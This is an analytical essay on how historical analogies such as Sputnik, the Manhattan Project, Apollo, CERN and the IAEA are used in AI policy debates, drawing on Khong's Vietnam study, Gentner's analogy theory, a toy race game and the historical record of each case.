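# How historical analogies shape AI safety policy

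## The main precedents and what they are used to argue

Historical analogies are common in arguments about AI policy. Politicians, officials and company leaders compare advanced AI with Sputnik, the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the European physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They use each comparison to recommend how fast to build AI, how much to keep secret and whether to work with rivals.

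The advice can point in opposite directions. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Commission gives Congress non-binding advice on how trade with China affects national security, and all twelve members approved the report. They asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before those of other customers.

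Eighteen months earlier, three leaders of OpenAI had asked for nearly the reverse. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", where superintelligence meant AI far more capable than AGI. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested an agreed limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

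The Commission's and OpenAI's proposals both draw on nuclear history. The Commission looked to the building of the bomb, which led it to propose a rapid national program to develop AI. OpenAI looked to the inspections that came later and proposed international limits on AI development.

Both comparisons are still in use. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Altman repeated his call for an IAEA-like body at a summit in New Delhi a year later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". It also reports that the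 White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure at the same meeting.

### Analogies, frames and races

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case resembles a named past event or institution, called the source case, and that people should understand or handle the present case in a similar way. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, most of which are not historical, such as a brain, an alien, a tool, and "autocomplete on steroids".

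Anyone who argues from a historical analogy makes one claim about what happened in the past and why, and another that AI shares the features that mattered then. The second claim often goes unstated, but Vermeer (2024) spells it out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He argues that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. He thinks the governance of genetic engineering might be a better model for AI that is easy to get but may still be very dangerous, and he suggests the internet as a model for low-risk AI. The Commission's recommendation has no such conditions.

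A frame is broader than a historical analogy, since a speaker can frame an issue with or without a historical comparison. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition in 1993, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience* reproduces. He said people frame an issue when they select and emphasize certain parts of it in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the wrong or what to do. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) applies this definition to British news about generative AI.

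The race frame presents AI development as a contest between countries or companies. Journalists use it constantly, and Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* describes a version in which whoever innovates fastest wins. "We are in a race with China" uses the frame but is not a historical analogy, because it doesn't refer to a past event. "This is our Sputnik moment" is both a historical analogy and a use of the race frame. A call for an IAEA for AI is a historical analogy that doesn't use the race frame.

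Some cases fall between a historical analogy and the race frame. "It's an AI arms race," the financial analyst Dan Ives told The Hill. The phrase recalls the Cold War, but Ives pointed to no particular arms race and drew no lesson from one, so it belongs with the race frame. The frame can also outlast the analogy that came with it. Liu and Widder (*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, 2026) observe that commentators greeted the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1 as a new Sputnik in January 2025, and that Washington and Silicon Valley have responded to each major Chinese release since then by simply asking who is winning.

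The distinction between the Sputnik analogy and the race frame matters because much of the research on AI rhetoric measures the frame alone, or measures both together. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched millions of news articles for what it calls the Competition frame, in which AI development is a race between two or more actors. The search looked for "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, but also for "battle", "rivalry", "conflict" and "strategic advantage", and combined all the matches in one total. That total is a fair measure of how often journalists wrote about AI as a contest, but it doesn't show how often they invoked Sputnik or whether the analogy persuaded anyone. Experiments raise the same difficulty. If volunteers read that China is about to overtake the United States and then favour more spending, the experiment has tested the race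 frame. Testing the analogy would require comparing volunteers who read the warning with the historical case included against a second group who read the same warning without it.

### The five source cases

The Soviet Union launched **Sputnik**, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, partly as a contribution to an international year of geophysical research and partly to show what its rockets could do. The launch alarmed the American public and Congress, and within a year the United States had created NASA, a civilian space agency.

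The **Manhattan Project** was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942, at first because the United States feared Germany would build a bomb sooner, and spent about $2 billion. Its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

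**Apollo** was NASA's programme to land people on the Moon. President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a landing by the end of the decade. The first crew landed in July 1969, and twelve astronauts had walked on the Moon by the end of 1972. The programme cost about $25 billion. Apollo and the Manhattan Project are the usual examples of a crash programme, meaning a large, urgent, state-funded effort to reach one technical goal by a deadline.

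**CERN** is a laboratory near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954 to do fundamental physics together, with no military work. Its member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989.

The **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** is an organisation in Vienna linked to the United Nations. Its member states set it up in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are a form of verification, which is how parties to an agreement make sure the others are keeping it. IAEA inspectors now work under agreements with more than 180 countries.

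### What people infer from each case

The table lists the lessons that people who make each comparison usually draw from it, whether or not the historical record supports them.

| Source case | Speed | Secrecy | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | A rival has caught up, so invest and build faster | Usually left open | Unite political parties at home and outdo the rival |
| Manhattan Project | Concentrate money and talent, and finish first | Guard the work closely | One government and its contractors, perhaps with close allies |
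| Apollo | Set a public goal with a deadline and pay for it | Compete in full view | Win alongside allies |
| CERN | Let the needs of research set the pace | Share results widely | Governments pool money and equipment |
| IAEA | Hold back the most capable systems until they pass inspection | Let inspectors in, and protect dangerous details | Rivals accept the same rules |

The Sputnik row describes Washington's reaction after DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase to his colleagues on 27 January 2025 (Schumer 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record). He made the comparison at more length, without mentioning secrecy, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*.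 He told the Senate that Sputnik began a space race that America won, called DeepSeek a "wakeup call", and said both parties should now make the investments that would keep China from reaching AGI first.

Others rejected the comparison with Sputnik or the lesson drawn from it. The Hill's opinion piece *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment* rejected the comparison in its title. In *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, a column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Shao (2026) allowed that the phrase might sound like a grudging compliment to China, but objected that it treats one country's gain as the other's loss. Shao argued that American strength in basic research and Chinese strength in manufacturing fit together. A week later, Siskind (2026) used the comparison in *China's Sputnik moment*, telling American readers that today's Sputnik is an AI model from an adversary that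 does not share their values.

People who cite Apollo tend to call it the space race. "Just like we won the space race," the Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the United States "and its allies" must win the AI race. That sentence uses the analogy to support both competition with China and cooperation with allies.

Proposals for a CERN or an IAEA for AI are a little different because they offer a template for an institution. The Institute for Law & AI points out that such a template carries assumptions. Someone who accepts the phrase "an IAEA for AI" may also have accepted three claims that each need their own argument: that AI needs governing at the global level, that no existing body will do, and that countries could set up a new one.

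The table shows how people usually use each precedent, but there are exceptions. The OpenAI post that called for something like an IAEA for AI also raised the possibility that major governments could set up a single project for existing AI efforts to join, which is closer to CERN. Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. This comparison is an argument against leaving such decisions to one person, rather than advice about racing.

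### What AI is supposed to resemble

The AI half of each comparison is less settled than the historical half, starting with the goal. The Commission defines AGI as AI "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then adds that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those standards are very different, because a system could equal an ordinary person in every domain and still fall far short of the best mathematician or surgeon. The people running a crash programme have to know when they have finished, and this definition of AGI does not make that as obvious as a bomb test or a Moon landing did.

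Governments sponsored all five source cases, whereas private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier AI (the most capable models of the time) and sell it to the public. Gibbons emphasizes this difference. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while the harm she fears from AI comes later, when people misuse a model that a company has already released. A policymaker who wants a Manhattan Project for AI therefore has to decide what to do with the companies. The Commission proposed giving them government contracts.

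Finally, AI may be the wrong kind of thing to compare with a bomb or a rocket. Many economists and policy writers regard it as a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy, like electricity. The Institute for Law & AI's list also includes comparisons with electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine, which draw attention to how widely people use AI and who gains from it. Arriving first could matter more than anything else if AI is like the bomb, but if it is like electricity, there is no single point at which a country wins the race, and one that invents the best models may gain less than one that puts good models to work everywhere. AI could resemble both, since a general-purpose technology can have military uses in which a short lead matters a lot.

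### Changing a decision or describing one

None of this establishes that the comparisons changed what governments funded or regulated, or what companies built. They may only have changed how people described those decisions.

Liu and Widder think that race talk does change policy. On their account, officials use claims about an AI race to authorise spending, restrictions and institutions, and then cite the results as proof of the race. In their example, American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for the Chinese market, DeepSeek successfully trained its model on that chip, and officials in Washington took its success as a reason for more controls. The account is plausible, but Liu and Widder compared what officials, state media and internet users wrote about DeepSeek, and it is hard to tell from such material whether Washington would have tightened the controls anyway for ordinary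 military reasons. Their argument is also mainly about the race frame, for which Sputnik is the most famous precedent.

Schumer's first speech shows how easily an analogy can look like a cause. He told the Senate that DeepSeek's announcement "is precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress", but that Congress sat in 2023 and 2024, and the announcement came in January 2025. He may have meant that he had expected something like it. Even so, AI was his priority before the announcement, and the Sputnik comparison gave him a vivid new reason to ask for what he already wanted. Nobody can tell from the speech whether the comparison also won him votes or money that he would not otherwise have had.

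## How an analogy can change a decision, and how to tell whether it did

Students of war face the same problem. In the twentieth century, American leaders repeatedly cited the lessons of past wars when they considered new ones, but their speeches seldom show whether those lessons influenced their decisions or only helped justify them. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to reconstruct President Lyndon Johnson's decisions to bomb North Vietnam in February 1965 and to send a large ground force to South Vietnam that July.

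Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. A leader can use a past case to define what is happening, judge what is at stake and find a remedy. Once advisers have proposed options, the leader can also use the case to assess each option's chances of success, morality and dangers.

### Korea and the choices of 1965

The Korean War was the past case that mattered most in Khong's account. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The United States and its allies drove the invaders back, but when they advanced towards the Chinese border, China sent in its army. The war ended in 1953 close to where it had begun.

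An official who saw Vietnam as another Korea could use the analogy for all of Khong's tasks. In this view, the fighting was an invasion by a communist North rather than a civil war. More than South Vietnam was at stake, because an aggressor who succeeded there would try again elsewhere. The remedy was American force, which had saved South Korea and would probably work a second time. It was right to defend the victim of an attack. The danger was that too much force would bring in China.

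Khong's argument depends heavily on that fear of China. Johnson's advisers gave him options ranging from withdrawal to heavy, rapid bombing of the North, and he chose to bomb gradually and then to send a large but limited army. A general wish to stop communism would have fitted the harsher options at least as well. The memory of 1950 helps explain why Johnson rejected them.

Officials drew on other cases too. Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, suggested that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated a French garrison in 1954, suggested that the United States would also lose in Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, privately pressed the French comparison on Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered in a private memo of June 1965 that the comparison did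 not hold because France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home.

### Thinking or selling

Many people suspect that leaders decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. In *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), Joe Donato, a historian with the US Army, adapts an old joke about statistics to say that politicians use history as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination". On this view, Johnson wanted to avoid losing a war for ordinary strategic and electoral reasons, and Korea and Munich helped him sell the policy. If Korea had persuaded nobody, he would have sent the same troops and cited another case, since history offers a precedent for nearly anything.

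Khong has a good reply. Officials used the analogies with one another in secret, when they had no public to win over. The Korean analogy also fits the particular option Johnson chose, whereas a wish to justify a war fits any option that includes fighting one. And officials kept using the analogy after Ball had pointed out its faults. If they had chosen it only because it was useful in debate, they might have looked for a better one.

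Private use of an analogy is limited evidence that it shaped a decision, because people also sell policies in private. Bundy's memo, for example, was advocacy aimed at one reader. The fit between Korea and the chosen option is better evidence, but Johnson had another reason to keep the war small, since a larger one would have endangered his domestic programme in Congress. Khong makes a strong case that officials reasoned with analogies, but it is less certain that Johnson would have chosen differently if nobody had mentioned Korea.

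*Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a review of later research, supports Khong's view. It concludes from case studies and cognitive science that analogies are much more than "cheap talk". The case studies probably overstate how often analogies matter, because scholars tend to study decisions in which officials talked about history a great deal.

An analogy can also justify one person's decision and change another's. Suppose a president settles on a policy for military reasons and then uses an analogy to win over Congress. The analogy did not cause the president's choice, but it may have caused the vote, and without that vote the policy may not have been funded. Likewise, a senator who already wanted to spend more on AI could have changed a colleague's mind by mentioning Sputnik. Anyone who claims that an analogy only justified a decision therefore has to specify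 whose decision they mean.

Khong studied a president choosing among options, but people may have narrowed those options long before. The Institute for Law & AI notes that comparisons can affect which technologies people invent, which experts study the effects, which problems lawmakers take up, which remedies they consider and how judges later apply the law. In the early 1950s, for instance, Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools for thinking rather than machines that might think, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But Soviet officials were campaigning against American ideas in general, and attacked genetics and linguistics as well, so the field might have suffered whatever comparison its supporters had used.

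Courts are easier to study because lawyers argue openly over comparisons. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators described the models as sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Others have answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps no copy. A judge who accepts the collage comparison is much more likely to find that the companies infringed copyright.

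### What carries over from the past case

Vietnam and Korea differed in many ways, yet an official still got from "Vietnam is like Korea" to "China may intervene". The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) proposed an explanation that most researchers still accept. It distinguished attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (a planet revolves around the sun). To interpret an analogy, people match the things in one case to the things in the other, drop most of the attributes and try to keep the relations.

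People carry over only some relations when they draw an analogy. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they carry over the idea that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter. Gentner argued that this is because mass belongs to a connected system. The sun's mass, its pull on a planet and the planet's orbit depend on one another, while the sun's heat plays no part in the orbit. She called the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports general agreement that people match relations in roughly this way, and describes the preference for causal and mathematical systems as a key assumption of Gentner's theory.

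When people match two cases, they infer that other relations from the old case hold in the new one. In Korea, an American advance towards China's border caused China to enter the war. An official who matched North Vietnam to North Korea could conclude that invading North Vietnam would also bring China into the war, even without new intelligence about Chinese intentions. An analogy can change a decision in this way because the person who uses it forms a new belief about the present.

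Gentner's theory also helps separate good objections from bad ones. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to do work. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that does not support the comparison, and finding a square battery would not weaken it. Similarly, Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries that diplomats had divided along a line of latitude, with communists in the north, but these likenesses proved very little. Ball's objections were about causes. The Korean War had begun with an open invasion, and South Korea had a fairly stable government. In South Vietnam, rebels inside the country did much of the fighting, and the government kept falling. If driving back an invader would not end the rebellion, the Korean remedy would fail.

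The same reasoning applies to an IAEA for AI. It matters a great deal whether AI meets Vermeer's condition, which is that outsiders can monitor the physical assets it depends on, and very little that AI is not radioactive.

Gentner described how people interpret an analogy once they have one, not why a particular case comes to mind. Laboratory work suggests that surface resemblance plays a large part in which case people recall. Her theory also concerns what people believe about the two cases, and those beliefs may be false. Someone who misunderstands why the Manhattan Project succeeded will carry that mistake over to AI.

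### Checking an analogy before acting on it

Two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, designed a way to catch such mistakes. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they complained that officials facing a crisis went straight to asking what to do. Their remedy, which Donato summarises, begins with three lists: what is known about the situation, what is unclear and what people are presuming. When somebody brings up a past case, the staff then write down how it resembles the present one and how it differs. May's rule of thumb was that staff who couldn't find at least three similarities and three differences needed to discuss the comparison more.

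The lists would be useful almost at once if applied to the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. It is known that private companies build the leading American models, and unclear what would count as reaching AGI. Supporters presume that China is racing for the same goal and that whoever gets there first will keep a decisive advantage. People who repeat the words "Manhattan Project" can easily mistake these presumptions for known facts, because the original project began with a real fear of a German bomb.

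Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. They called this Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked it in 1976, when American officials were planning mass vaccination against swine flu. A government that is racing because it believes its rival is racing should be able to say what it would expect to see if the rival were not racing. Neustadt and May suggested putting odds on outcomes as well, so that "it might work" becomes a number that others can challenge.

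Gentner's theory improves the method by showing why the likenesses and differences should not all count equally. A staff member could easily find three trivial likenesses between any two events. The useful ones belong to the causal chain behind the recommendation, and a single difference that breaks that chain can outweigh many similarities.

Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers mentioned several past events and examined them unusually carefully. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but kept the one between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Donato, that comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to launch the strike. It made a sudden attack on a small country look shameful, which is the moral use of analogy on Khong's list, but it was no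 help in judging whether a strike would destroy the missiles.

The crisis is weak evidence that the method works, because the method did not yet exist. Neustadt and May looked back at a success and saw in it the habits they wanted to teach. Donato admits that it would be simplistic to credit Kennedy's use of history with ending the crisis, and that such methods do not guarantee good results. He still expects them to sharpen debate and improve decisions, and wants governments to build them into formal planning. But these methods can't help much if the person in charge has already decided and wants a precedent to quote.

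### When the two domains differ

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike: they borrow concepts from it, take warnings from it, and use it to widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Critics of nuclear comparisons often say that AI is too different, because it has private developers and uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics overlook how researchers use the comparison.

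Concepts seem to survive large differences between the historical case and the new one, up to a point. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could attack the other's computing infrastructure. The concept is clear even though data centres are nothing like missiles, but the hoped-for deterrence can work only if a country can notice a rival's bid in time and stop it.

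Another of Hatz's examples depends less on nuclear history. Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model of a technology race that combines the fear and mistrust of a nuclear arms race with the uncertain rewards of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The researchers took an idea from the nuclear case, but readers can check the result against the model's assumptions without deciding whether AI resembles the bomb.

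Warnings need a closer match, because the two cases must share whatever caused the original failure. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind them by then. His warning applies only if AI secrets leak about as easily as nuclear ones did. Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons do not matter here, so Hatz is right that the two need not be alike overall.

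Hatz adds that a difference can be a lesson. Researchers who asked whether the IAEA would work for AI found that its inspectors depend on physical materials, and that software offers nothing similar to inspect. Several of them turned instead to computer chips, which are at least physical and come from a small number of suppliers. The failed comparison helped them only because they knew why nuclear inspections had worked. Understanding that takes more study than most people who propose an IAEA for AI have room to show.

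An analogy needs the least resemblance to AI when it is used to widen the range of policies under discussion. After the Second World War, American officials proposed that countries hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. Anyone who suggests something similar for AI can point out that serious people with real power once considered it. This shows that the idea is discussable, but not that it would work, and governments never carried out the original proposal. The same kind of argument works equally well for the opposite policy, since the Manhattan Project makes a secret national crash programme sound thinkable too. Hatz speaks of "legitimizing" bold proposals, which comes very close to using history to promote a policy rather than to think about it.

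Her sample also limits what she can conclude. She left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so the remaining authors were likely to have found the comparison useful. They were also researchers with time to write about where the comparison fails, which a minister who says "Manhattan Project" in a speech rarely does.

Her claim therefore holds in a narrower form. She concedes that the three uses benefit from "some minimal commonality" but does not say what kind. Gentner's theory suggests that it has to lie in the causal relations behind the recommendation. A long list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons refutes an argument only if one of them means those relations don't hold for AI, and a list of similarities supports it only if some of them are part of those relations.

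### One race at two levels of risk

An invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how much a decision can depend on a single assumption. Two rivals are developing the same technology, and each can either rush or take care. Being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, it will be first. Rushing can cause a disaster, in which case each rival loses 1,000 and neither gets the prize. If neither rushes, there is no disaster.

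A rival that rushes alone, with a chance *p* of disaster, has an expected result of 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*. If *p* is 1%, this is 99 − 10 = 89. The table gives the expected result for one rival under each combination of choices. In the low-risk column, the chance of disaster is 1% whether one or both rush. In the high-risk column, it is 10% if one rushes and 12% if both do.

| This rival | The other rival | Low risk | High risk |
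|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 50 | 50 |
| Rushes | Takes care | 89 | −10 |
| Takes care | Rushes | −10 | −100 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 39.5 | −76 |

At low risk, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Rushing brings a payoff of 89 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 39.5 instead of −10 against one that rushes. So both rush and expect 39.5 each, although each would get 50 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely much on the other's promise to take care, because each would gain by breaking it, so an agreement would need verification and a penalty for cheating.

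When the risk is high, the best reply to a careful rival is now to take care, which yields 50 instead of −10, so neither side gains by cheating on an agreement to take care. But the best reply to a rival that rushes is still to rush, which yields −76 instead of −100. Each side would like to take care but fears being the only one. With these payoffs, a leader should take care if the chance that the other side will rush is below about 71%.

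When a rival is being careful, being careful too becomes the better choice once the risk of disaster from one side rushing alone passes about 4.5%. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster to within a few percentage points, so people can easily base their estimate on a historical analogy instead. Someone who thinks of the space race, where haste might kill a crew but would not ruin both countries, will probably assume a low risk. Someone who thinks of the nuclear arms race will probably assume a high one. The two may then give opposite advice, and each may feel that it comes from history, when most of it comes from their unstated estimates of the risk.

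Analogies can affect the other numbers too. A leader who thinks of the original race for the bomb may put the chance that the rival is rushing well above 71%, and so rush even at high risk. A leader who thinks of electricity may believe that being second is nearly as good as being first. If second place were worth 80 instead of 0, taking care would be the best reply to a careful rival even at a 1% risk, because it would be worth 90, compared with 89 for rushing.

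Real governments and companies have more than two choices, and they can watch each other and change course. The example is useful mainly for questioning an analogy. People can identify the comparison's assumptions about the risk, the prize and the rival's behaviour, then look for evidence about each, instead of debating whether AI is "like" the bomb or the Moon landing.

### Four tests

To find out whether an analogy changed a real decision, political scientists use process tracing. They reconstruct the decision step by step from dated records, to see whether the supposed cause came first and left marks on the result. For an analogy, the useful questions are these:

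1. Did the analogy come before the decision?
2. Did specific features of the source case pass into the result?
3. Does the analogy appear in private records?
4. Would other motives have sufficed without it?

Dates can rule out an analogy as the cause of a decision, but they can't establish that it mattered. If a government approves a programme in March and first compares it with Apollo in May, the comparison did not cause the approval, though it could still have affected a budget vote in June. An analogy made before a decision may also have made no difference, since officials mention many past events that nobody acts on.

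A policy's specific features are better evidence that an analogy shaped it than its budget or name. Almost any alarm about a rival can lead to more spending, so a bigger budget is weak evidence of which analogy influenced the decision, or whether one did. If a government could have paid companies through ordinary contracts but instead put an army general in charge of AI research and moved the scientists to secret towns, as the United States did for the atomic bomb, that would be stronger evidence. A name is very weak evidence, because an official can call a grant scheme an "Apollo programme" after everyone has agreed on its contents.

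Private records help because officials have less reason to perform in them. Khong could read declassified memos and meeting notes a quarter of a century after the events. People who study recent AI decisions mostly can't, since governments keep such papers secret and companies have no duty to publish theirs, so these researchers can't infer anything from the lack of a private mention of an analogy. If they do find one, it is better evidence that the analogy affected the decision if the official was working out what to do than if he was trying to persuade a colleague.

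The question about other motives is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun a decision without the analogy. The best substitute is to compare people or governments that had similar motives and information but thought of different cases. Ball and Bundy, for example, served the same president and gave him opposite advice. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s. His doubts about Vietnam may have come from what he learned in that work, with Dien Bien Phu as a convenient way to express them.

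Asking the same questions of many cases makes it harder to explain away the awkward ones. The political scientists George and Bennett recommend this structured comparison, which scholars devised partly to discourage leaders from relying on one analogy at a time. An analogy may also explain only part of a decision. Other motives may fully explain why a government acted, while the analogy explains how it acted. Johnson had plenty of reasons to fight in Vietnam, but Khong believes the analogy with the Korean War explains his choice to bomb slowly.

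## Sputnik, the Manhattan Project and Apollo against the historical record

People who draw a historical analogy apply their beliefs about the past to the present, and those who cite Sputnik, the Manhattan Project or Apollo often believe things that historians have corrected. The most important correction for AI is that in all three cases, Americans raced against a country that was less advanced, or less committed, than they thought.

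### Sputnik

The United States government had expected something like Sputnik for years before the launch. People who announce a "Sputnik moment" usually have a simpler story in mind, in which a rival surprised the country and it responded by spending freely and winning. The research group RAND predicted in 1946 that a satellite would have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb, and the CIA wrote in 1955 that the first country to launch one would gain "incalculable prestige". *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) recounts these warnings and President Eisenhower's refusal to act on them. The Army had rockets that could have put a satellite in orbit in 1956, but Eisenhower gave the job to Vanguard, a slower programme that used Navy research rockets, because he wanted the first American satellite to look scientific.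 He also cared more about matching Soviet long-range missiles.

Eisenhower even stood to gain from the Soviet Union launching a satellite first. The CIA was secretly developing spy satellites, and the United States needed other countries to accept that a satellite could pass over their territory. Sputnik set that precedent when it passed over other countries, including the United States.

Sputnik was a crude machine that Soviet engineers built in a month. It carried a simple radio transmitter whose battery died after three weeks. About five weeks before the launch, the Soviet Union had announced a missile that could reach any part of the world. The missile was a far greater danger to American cities than Sputnik, but the international press paid little attention to the announcement.

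Barnhart explains the difference by distinguishing security races from prestige races. In a security race, a country builds whatever best covers its military weaknesses, which can be a secret weapon. In a prestige race, it tries to convince everyone that everyone else admires it. This requires an achievement that draws attention, that few others can match and that laypeople can understand. Anyone with a radio could hear Sputnik, and people watched for it through binoculars. She adds that a leading country enters a prestige race only with a rival close to its own rank. The Soviet Union had matched the American atomic bomb in four years and the hydrogen bomb in nine months, and Western analysts greatly overestimated its economic growth.

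The alarm grew over the autumn. A second Sputnik carried a dog into orbit in November, and in December the first Vanguard rocket to carry a satellite exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on how the country had fallen behind. The Army launched an American satellite in January 1958. The next month the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later paid for much of the early research on AI. In July Congress created NASA out of an existing aeronautics agency and kept it civilian, as Eisenhower wanted.

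The National Defense Education Act followed in September. It put about $1 billion into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Its sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal aid for students well before Sputnik, and Elliott had already begun hearings. Earlier education bills had died in fights over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. The launch probably gave Hill and Elliott the votes they needed, and Hill's staff put "Defense" in the title to help win them.

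The same alarm produced the "missile gap", the claim by politicians and journalists that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Eisenhower doubted it, partly because American spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956, but he could not publish the photographs, which left the public with the more frightening story. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for these missiles. Some earlier forecasts had been in the hundreds. Kennedy's administration still went ahead with a large missile force.

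Advocates of faster AI development are right that Sputnik increased government spending and brought the parties together. They say less about which spending was still useful once the fear behind it proved false. Graduate fellowships and basic research would have been useful whichever country was ahead, but that is much harder to argue for missiles built to close a gap that did not exist.

### The Manhattan Project

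The record supports much of what people say about the Manhattan Project's speed, at least after the government began to take it seriously. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) counts three years of minor commitment, in which an American committee spent about $15 million. Its head, Lyman Briggs, received an advanced British study of the bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. In September 1942 the project got an energetic Army manager, Leslie Groves, and a high priority for scarce supplies. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

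The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. At its peak in 1944 it took 0.4% of the country's economic output and employed about 125,000 people, and perhaps half a million worked on it in all. Yet it cost only as much as nine days of the war, and the United States spent nearly three times as much on military clothing. About 80% of the money went to the factories and reactors that made the uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

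Much of this money paid for pursuing several approaches at once, in case some failed. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work best, so the project tried several. It also developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb side by side and, by Ord's account, finished the first of each within three days of the other.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue that a crash programme could succeed because physicists had already worked out the principles and everyone knew what a bomb had to do. They say researchers understand intelligence much less well and do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, so spending the same money on it would be riskier. They may overstate how settled the science was. Physicists isolated plutonium only in 1941, and the plutonium bomb needed a new and very difficult technique, implosion. Ord doubts the project would have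 mastered it in time without three particular experts. Martin and Halina also wrote, in about 2019, that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget, but AI companies now spend several times that amount in a year.

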